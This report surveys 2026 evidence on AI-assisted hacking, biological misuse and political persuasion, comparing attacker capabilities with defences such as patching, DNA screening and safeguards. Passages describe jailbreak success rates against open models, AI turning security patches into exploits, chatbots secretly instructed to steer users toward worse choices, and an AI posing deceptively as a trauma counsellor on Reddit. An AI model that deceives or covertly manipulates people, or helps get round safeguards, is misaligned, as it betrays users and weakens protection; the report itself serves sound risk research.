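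Firefox still had flaws after all that work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more that nobody had disclosed. Some may have been in new code, and a better model may find what an older one missed, so one thorough search is not enough.

Other projects are much further behind. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of it:

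| Anthropic's ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use, calls this "a staggering failure". But the ledger undercounts repairs. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed, and Mozilla repaired more than 217 in one release. A later count, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), covers 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. Although most had no confirmed repair, 629 (12%) did, compared with 0.6% of all the findings in the November ledger.

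Many open-source projects depend on a few people, often volunteers, who have to check every report before they can act on it. Checking a false report may take a volunteer an evening, even though Anthropic spends almost nothing to produce it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service by November. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as minor. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real, but that figure comes from the ledger, and the scanning service leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

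VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that the flaws were fixed in time. Determining which explanation is right would require knowing how often attackers use similar flaws that stay unfixed.

The evidence for AI-assisted patching is partial because it documents repairs but not their effect on break-ins. Better models could also speed up repairs, which are the slow part, and OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested repairs along with the 81 flaws it reported. But somebody who knows the program still has to check that a repair doesn't break anything else.

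### When a repair gives the flaw away

A published security fix can show attackers the flaw it repairs before users have installed the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on their own copies of Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each in computing costs. The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on the victim's computer.

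The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, and about as much on Google's Chrome without breaking into it. They also reported another flaw that their attacks on the latest versions had relied on. Mozilla has fixed it, which should make the next attempt harder.

Anthropic found in June that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 Firefox patches and 8 of 21 Windows patches into working attacks. The slowest Windows attack took less than six hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026*, reports that real attackers exploited a flaw in the AI tool Langflow 20 hours after its disclosure and one in the program Marimo in under 10 hours.

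The number of days a user is exposed is

exposure = *r* + *i* − *a*

where *r* is the wait between the publication of a repair and the release that contains it, *i* is the time the user takes to install that release, and *a* is the time an attacker needs. Suppose a repair waits seven days for the next release. The table shows the exposure of a home user who installs it a day later and of a hospital that tests updates for 30 days first:

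| Attacker needs | Home user is exposed for | Hospital is exposed for |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | No time | 16 days |
| 2 days | 6 days | 35 days |
| No time | 8 days | 37 days |

Attackers will therefore gain little just by getting even faster. Nearly all the remaining exposure comes from the two delays that defenders control. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship. The installation delay is harder to shorten, because companies have to test updates to avoid crashes and many updates require them to shut systems down temporarily.

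Patching can also help attackers, who can study each repair that Glasswing's partners make to public code. A burst of patching therefore helps people who update quickly and may hurt those who don't. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days to work on a serious flaw before its details become public. The deadline should speed up repairs, but it will also expose unrepaired flaws in projects that can't meet it.

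### Software with a proof

A machine-checked proof rules out a whole class of flaws. Programmers normally test software on sample inputs because they can't try every possible input. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ of them, and trying them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. A proof uses logical reasoning about the code to cover every input, and a separate program checks each step.

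Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. A model that can program can also draft proofs, and a wrong draft does little harm because the checking program rejects it.

Each proof covers only a specified property. For example, a proof might establish only that a program can't crash from a memory error on inputs up to a set size. The program could still have other kinds of flaws, and no proof stops an employee from giving a password to a fraudster.

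But this defence should hold up better than the others as attackers improve. Attackers can't exploit a flaw that isn't there, however skilled they are, and better AI should make proofs easier to write. Programmers would have to renew a proof whenever they changed the code, but this once serious obstacle may now be small. Support is partial for now, because nobody has measured how many attacks the proofs prevent.

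### Safeguards and missing knowledge

Developers can also try to stop their own models from helping attackers. In simulated attacks, Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods of getting past safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, but others found the same weakness in open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused AISI only occasionally, and no safeguard interrupted Epoch AI's work on Firefox.

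Safeguards on closed models have been shown to help, at least against simple methods. They protect defenders' head start but can't lengthen it, because an attacker who can't get past them can use an open-weight model a few months later. They also hinder legitimate security work, which is why Anthropic sorts defenders into three levels of access, as Drew Todd explains in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

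A developer can also remove material about cyberattacks from the training data, so that the model knows less about them. This could still work after the model's weights are released. In an invented example, a new model scores 90% on a hacking test if trained on this material and 80% if not, and its predecessor scored 30%. Removing the material would reduce the gain from 60 points to 50, so the developer would give up only a sixth of the improvement.

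A loss that small is plausible, because much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which no developer wants to remove. Someone who downloads the model could also train it on the missing material. It would be worth measuring how much of the lost skill that would restore and how much it would cost.

### Harm so far

Harm to ordinary people has not risen as quickly as these abilities. Epoch AI and Ipsos surveyed American adults about cyber incidents in June 2026, around the launch of Claude Fable 5, and again in September. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Yafah Edelman reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one.

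This evidence is useful because it concerns victims rather than benchmark results. But a poll that asks people about their own lives may miss attacks on companies, such as those that close a factory or steal designs.

Small changes can also disappear in the noise. Epoch AI's October poll with Ipsos, on a different subject, had 2,015 respondents. Suppose the cyber polls were about as large and 10% of people reported an incident in June. The 95% margin of error on the change between two such polls is

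1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 2,000)

or about 1.9 percentage points. A rise from 10% to 11.5% would therefore have looked like chance, although it would mean about four million more victims.

Scams make it still harder to see a change in break-ins. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found in the spring that about nine in ten Americans had encountered a cyberattack or an attempted scam, and that 17% had lost money to a scam. Scams mostly work by deceiving people, so they can succeed even if all software is up to date.

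The September poll also came too early to show much about GLM-5.3, which had been out for only a few weeks. Criminals need time to adopt a new tool, and victims of data theft often don't find out for months.

Figures on organisations are less reassuring but hard to interpret. International Business Times' *AI Is Getting Consistently Better At Hacking. Data Breach Notices Are Climbing* (2026) reports that the Identity Theft Resource Center counted more data breaches in the first half of 2026 than in the previous period. Most of that half-year came before the release of Claude Fable 5, and all of it before GLM-5.3, so those models can't explain much of the rise.

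The security writer Adrian Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws by mid-September. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), he suggests that criminals don't need new flaws because so many victims haven't fixed the old ones. Criminals do use AI for other things, such as writing better phishing messages and copying websites. If he is right, cheaper attacks through new flaws will matter more once the old flaws start to run out.

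A few incidents do involve AI directly. In August, researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A wave of serious flaws in widely used software and an increase in reported hacks followed, in what some people called "Black October". A few weeks earlier, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this but admits that the events made him nervous. He mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but considers crypto a poor guide because thieves have robbed that industry for years. He also points out that a working attack is only one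 step, since the attacker in the Firefox case would still have to get people to visit the right page.

YouGov's *Which comes closer to your view about the technology outages* (2026) asked Americans about outages that hit companies and government agencies in November. Outages alone don't prove that attacks increased. According to EconoTimes, Jeremie Harris, who runs Gladstone AI, told reporters that hurried repairs can also cause disruptions.

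### Who is keeping up

Defence works best when one organisation can find a flaw, write the repair and install it. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Google's Chrome withstood an attempted attack that cost about $100,000. However, GLM-5.3 broke into six Mozilla releases in a row, even though Mozilla was repairing flaws faster than ever.

Volunteer projects and organisations that update slowly are falling behind. A critic of open-weight releases says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during the July break-in, and Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws. But maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, and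 a hospital with old software needs staff and spare equipment more than further reports of flaws.

The evidence for defensive use of AI as a whole is partial. It acts on the same flaws that attackers want, and the finding of flaws is keeping pace with the driver. The repairing and installing are not, except at a few well-staffed organisations. Whether patching can ever catch up depends partly on how many flaws exist, and researchers could estimate this the way biologists count fish. Two models would search the same version of a program separately. If they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, and *m* of these are the same, the total is roughly

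*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

If two models each find 100 flaws in a program and 50 of those are the same, the program has about 200 flaws, and a few more searches would find nearly all of them. If only 5 are the same, it has about 2,000, and attackers will keep finding flaws that defenders missed. The estimate will usually be too low, because both models find the easy flaws first.

It would help just as much to record, for each serious flaw, when the repair became public, when the first attack came, and how many machines had the update by then. Insurers could add what attacks cost organisations of different sizes. If losses in 2027 rise at organisations that take weeks to install updates but stay flat at those that take days, the main problem is slow installation. If losses rise at both, even the defenders who do everything quickly are not keeping up with attackers.

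## Biological misuse against practical barriers and screening

Software makers can release a fix within days of finding a flaw, but a new vaccine takes months at best. Most defences against a biological attack therefore have to work beforehand, by keeping people from making anything dangerous.

The driver here is expert advice from AI models, which could now help people do serious harm without the training they would otherwise need. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, as models have improved, many test questions are no longer useful for assessing new ones, and that recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk.

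Making a biological weapon takes practical laboratory skill as well as information, and some of the materials are hard to obtain. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers ask for. AI developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, block dangerous conversations, or train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

### Active Site's trial with novices

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The group recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

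The participants worked in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without human guidance, on five harmless tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus. The people who marked the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

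AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% of people grew cells to the required standard, against 55% in the other group, a gap that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, at 80% against 63%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

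The trial was too small for a firm answer because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Outside forecasters also overestimated the novices, predicting 12% and 27%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, those forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Under the combined estimate, an uplift that large is unlikely for mid-2025 models.

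### Unpractised hands or bad advice

Many people took the result as proof that laboratory skill can't be learned from text. This fits with participants in both groups naming YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. But the models also gave a lot of bad advice, which may also help explain the result.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the tasks. The work, by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, focused on a planning step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so the hands-on part looked like the main obstacle.

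According to the notebooks, only 29 people began their last attempt with a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. That rate may be too high for novices in general, because the people who got the plan right may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, faulty plans clearly explain part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

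Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest routes to harm need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. Their argument deserves some weight because it draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but it is expert judgment, not measurement. The low completion rates in Active Site's trial are evidence against their argument, at least for people new to laboratory work who have two months.

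Current models lack some of the judgment of experienced scientists. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so this weakness may not last long.

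Machines could also replace some of the manual skill. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory, AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built it, stocked it and intervened when equipment failed, and that the demonstrations involved only DNA, not cells or animals. Nobody has shown that a novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work.

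### Tests on paper with newer models

AI helps novices far more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of them.

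Developers run similar tests, but few had published any when Active Site began its trial. Of the seven developers covered in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic reported a trial.

Anthropic's later trials used people with PhDs in biology but no weapons experience. In April 2026 Anthropic gave them 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult piece of virus research. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the plan fail:

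| Group | Participants | Average number of fatal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete plan. The groups were small and the conditions varied a little, which may be why Opus 4.6 seems worse than its predecessor. The model alone (last row) did about as well as trained biologists did with its help, so the user's expertise no longer adds much on this kind of paper exercise.

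By the time it released Mythos 5, Anthropic thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also thought, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon.

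This doesn't contradict Active Site's result, since the models are about a year newer. But it is a judgment based largely on written work, and the November results have the same weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that 27 of 32 participants thought their task would have been impossible in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. METR's trial with programmers showed that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Graders gave no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

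Researchers have run many written tests of newer, stronger models, but they have not yet run a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

### Safeguards and false alarms

Biology safeguards have to find a few dangerous conversations among a huge number of harmless ones. Suppose ten out of ten million biology conversations are malicious, and a filter catches nine of them but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 100,000 harmless conversations to stop nine malicious ones. A stricter filter would catch more attackers but also annoy more scientists, so developers are under constant pressure to relax it.

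In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology conversations blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If nearly all the blocked conversations were innocent, the change reduced safety only slightly, but outsiders can't check whether they were. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that scientists who need the barred areas can apply for the less restricted Mythos models.

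Safeguards can also fail through carelessness. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering that the company had disclosed in its own risk report. Even with safeguards on, about nine in ten participants in the computer-based study with novices reported little difficulty getting the information they needed from the models.

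Some evidence suggests that monitoring catches people. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and notes that the company acted voluntarily. Nobody knows how many similar users it missed, or whether the five cases would have led to harm. Because these users were scientists, a lack of laboratory skill would do little to stop them.

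None of this works on open-weight models once people have downloaded them. Those models trail the best closed ones by only months, so the mid-2025 models that Active Site tested probably have open-weight equivalents by now.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can protect an open-weight model before release by removing dangerous biology from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous material without making them worse at unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge, even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

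Filtering training data should work better for biology than for hacking, where much of the skill comes from general programming. Dangerous biology is a narrower subject, and most users don't need it. But a filtered model could still use the information if given it, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Researchers have shown the effect only on small models and mostly with multiple-choice questions. Filtering also needs every leading developer of open-weight models to take part, since an attacker needs only one model that has the knowledge.

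### Screening DNA orders

Scientists who need a piece of DNA usually order it from a company. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks don't depend on whether the customer used an AI model, or which one.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen orders voluntarily. The group has long said that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, though this is its own estimate and an old one. Even if the estimate is right, screening that caught 97% of the dangerous orders members received would stop about 78% of all dangerous orders, assuming orders went to companies at random. But an attacker who knows which companies don't screen can order from one of those.

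In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used AI to design altered versions of harmful proteins and found that screening software missed many of them. They told the software's makers before publishing. After repairs, the software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The whole test took place on computers, so how many of the designs would have been harmful is unknown. Still, the study shows that screening needs regular repairs as design tools improve, and that the people responsible can make them quickly.

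Screening remains mostly voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces US practice to a series of reactions to events since 2002. A 2024 federal framework made screening a condition of research funding, but an executive order paused it in May 2025. The Counterfactual, a blog, reports that no replacement has followed and that no country legally requires all nucleic acid synthesis companies to screen.

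Several governments have considered mandatory screening. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would have the US Commerce Department require screening of orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). A California bill has similar aims, but an article in The Scientist argues that separate state rules would be easy to get around. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in its Biotech Act in December 2025. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. In October 2026, it also announced a laboratory that will use AI against biological threats, with up to £300 million in public and company support (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026).

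### How the barriers compare

| Barrier | Support | As models improve | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of laboratory work | Demonstrated for novices with mid-2025 models | Weakens as advice and automation get better | Still works |
| Obtaining materials | Partial | May weaken if AI helps with planning | Still works |
| Screening of DNA orders | Partial | Needs regular repair | Still works |
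| Refusals, filters and monitoring | Partial | Depends on the developer's effort | Doesn't work |
| Filtered training data | Demonstrated for small models only | May weaken if models infer what is missing | Works if done before release |

The grade for the difficulty of laboratory work is based on Active Site's trial, in which about 19 in 20 novices failed even with unrestricted AI. Some of that difficulty came from bad advice, which is already disappearing. Controls on materials exist, but the trial didn't test how well they work because Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory. Researchers have measured how much screening software catches in tests, but not how many attackers it stops.

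Mandatory screening looks like the most useful of these barriers to strengthen. It works against trained people as well as novices, and it doesn't depend on every AI developer cooperating. But nearly every DNA company has to take part, so the lack of laws requiring them to screen matters.

### A trial with people who sometimes succeed

Repeating Active Site's trial with 2026 models would show whether the barrier still holds for novices, but it would have to be much larger. For a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5% one-sided standard, each group needs roughly

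*n* = 8.57 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. To detect a doubling from 6.6%, that is about 350 per group. If the participants had some laboratory training and 30% of them succeeded without AI, 43 per group would be enough to detect a doubling.

The most informative trial would therefore give the same harmless tasks to novices and people with basic training. It would compare the internet alone with the best closed model, with its safeguards off, and with the best open-weight model. If AI doubled the trained group's success rate, the difficulty of laboratory work would no longer be a reliable barrier, and protection would have to depend mostly on screening. If neither model helped much, strong results on written tests would be a poor guide to the danger.

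One trial won't be enough. Active Site's trial was published six months after its last session, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with frontier models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the trial's co-authors, recommends a new trial every six months and says the main obstacle is finding people who can run them, not money.

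## Mass persuasion and forged media against resistant audiences

Misleading a country's voters takes only words, pictures and an audience, and AI now produces the words and pictures for almost nothing. A chatbot can hold thousands of text conversations a day and answer each person's objections, which used to take many paid callers. Governments, companies and fraudsters could use such tools to swing elections, sell bad products or turn people against each other.

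The opposing force is the audience. People have little time for politics, most already favour a party or trust particular news sources, and many ignore strangers. People who want false stories may already have more than enough of them. This resistance counts as a defence because it reduces what the models achieve without making them less persuasive.

### When people agree to listen

In four experiments with 6,923 online participants, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with increasingly skilled people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a stranger for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the stranger was a person or an AI. The table shows how much further they moved than a control group that chatted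 about something non-political:

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters, coached | About 8 more hours of research, and 8 with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
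| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and competed for a £1,000 prize. The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more claims that could be checked changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

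In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6p, and AI increased it by 21.3p. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points out that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to decisions about larger gifts.

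Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

AI can also shift people's political views during real election campaigns. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, a six-minute chat moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part.

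### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people don't set out to discuss politics. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.
- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
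- The rest used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The 21 points can't be compared directly with the smaller numbers Hackenburg and colleagues found, because the units differ. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 30, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would be about 11 points, close to their 13. So the two studies roughly agree about open conversations and differ mainly in whether people spent time on the argument.

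Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Simplified, the average effect on everyone a campaign targets is

effect = *r* × *a*

where *r* is the share of people who take in the message and *a* is how far it moves them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments *r* was close to 1, because participants were paid to have the conversation. Outside the laboratory it can be tiny. One campaign that texted voters with AI in 2026 reported that 1.7% replied, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* Even if every one of them had moved by 12.9 points, the average over all the targeted voters would have been 0.2 points. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, gives an even lower figure, with only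 73 of 8,000 people willing to discuss politics with an AI.

Campaigns still have to pay to reach people, which also explains why AI hasn't made campaigning almost free, even though the text itself costs next to nothing. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That is a saving of 25–52%.

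### Where resistance is weak

People seem much easier to steer when they ask for advice and have no loyalty to protect. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people use an AI to help with everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the AIs had secret instructions to promote a worse option. Those AIs raised the preference for worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. More than three quarters of the people they advised still called them helpful.

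Velez and colleagues' chatbot also hid its aim, so secrecy can't explain why it achieved so little. It had to wait for the subject to come up, and it argued against an opinion the user already held. The contrast is only suggestive, however, because Sabour and colleagues measured choices immediately and studied far fewer people.

The closest thing to a live test of covert persuasion took place on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. Linch recounts that researchers from Zurich secretly posted arguments written by GPT-4o, and that their accounts changed more minds than about 98% of users did. The AI lied freely, for instance by posing as a trauma counsellor. But people post on that forum to have their views challenged, so they are an unusually willing audience.

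Distrust of AI gives little protection against persuasion by itself. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Policy messages moved their views by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author.

Warning people about the persuader's aim has had mixed results. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling participants that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken its effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), first showing participants a card with the chatbot's aim and exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues in the experiment, by an estimated two points or more on each. Perhaps the instructions made it obvious that the chatbot would give only one side.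 Propagandists won't show such a card voluntarily, so a law or a platform's rules would have to require it.

### Pictures that pass for real

People can no longer reliably detect forged images by eye. In December 2026 Epoch AI reported that American adults identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025 the figure was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier experiment by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, found 62% accuracy over about 287,000 judgements. Participants did best with portraits and worst with landscapes.

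Suppose that one in ten pictures in a news feed is forged, and that a viewer correctly identifies 54% of the forgeries and 54% of the real pictures. When this viewer calls a picture fake, the chance that it really is fake is

(0.1 × 0.54) ÷ (0.1 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.46) = 11.5%

The chance was 10% before the viewer looked, so the viewer has learned almost nothing. At 71% accuracy, the chance would have risen to 21%. A viewer who becomes more suspicious will also reject more genuine pictures, which helps anyone who wants to dismiss real evidence.

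People who fail to spot a forged picture may still doubt what it shows because of who posted it, or because no newspaper has published it. Researchers have measured the decline in people's ability to spot forgeries by eye much better than its effect on what people believe.

### The demand for falsehood

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown because demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. A small minority read most of it, and they already have plenty to choose from. If a fake-news site triples its output but its readers still spend ten minutes a day on it, they read no more misinformation than before.

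They similarly doubted that AI would make falsehoods much more convincing, because forgers already had photo-editing software and crude fakes satisfy people who want to believe them. They also doubted that tailoring falsehoods to each reader would make them much more persuasive, and later experiments support that doubt. Argyle (2025) found little evidence that personalised messages, or a conversation with the AI, persuaded people much more than one generic message. Simon still thinks that persuading someone is easier than winning their attention, and that changing a view they already hold is hardest.

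The argument is weakest for people who haven't made up their minds. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise their belief as well as lower it, so it could create believers as well as serve existing ones. But correcting participants afterwards reversed the increase. When the AI argued for the theory, it also had little effect on what people wrote in mock social media posts, while it had a large effect when it argued against the theory. That should slow the spread of a falsehood from person to person.

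Demand can also rise suddenly. After an earthquake or an assassination, people want pictures before genuine ones are available, and a convincing forgery could meet that demand. An argument based on people's usual reading habits doesn't apply in those hours.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 gave campaigns strong reasons to use these tools. For *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), CBS News interviewed Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters.

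Tadepalli finds no sign that such efforts changed the results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that but lost heavily, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations have been no more successful. OpenAI's first report on them covered five that used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

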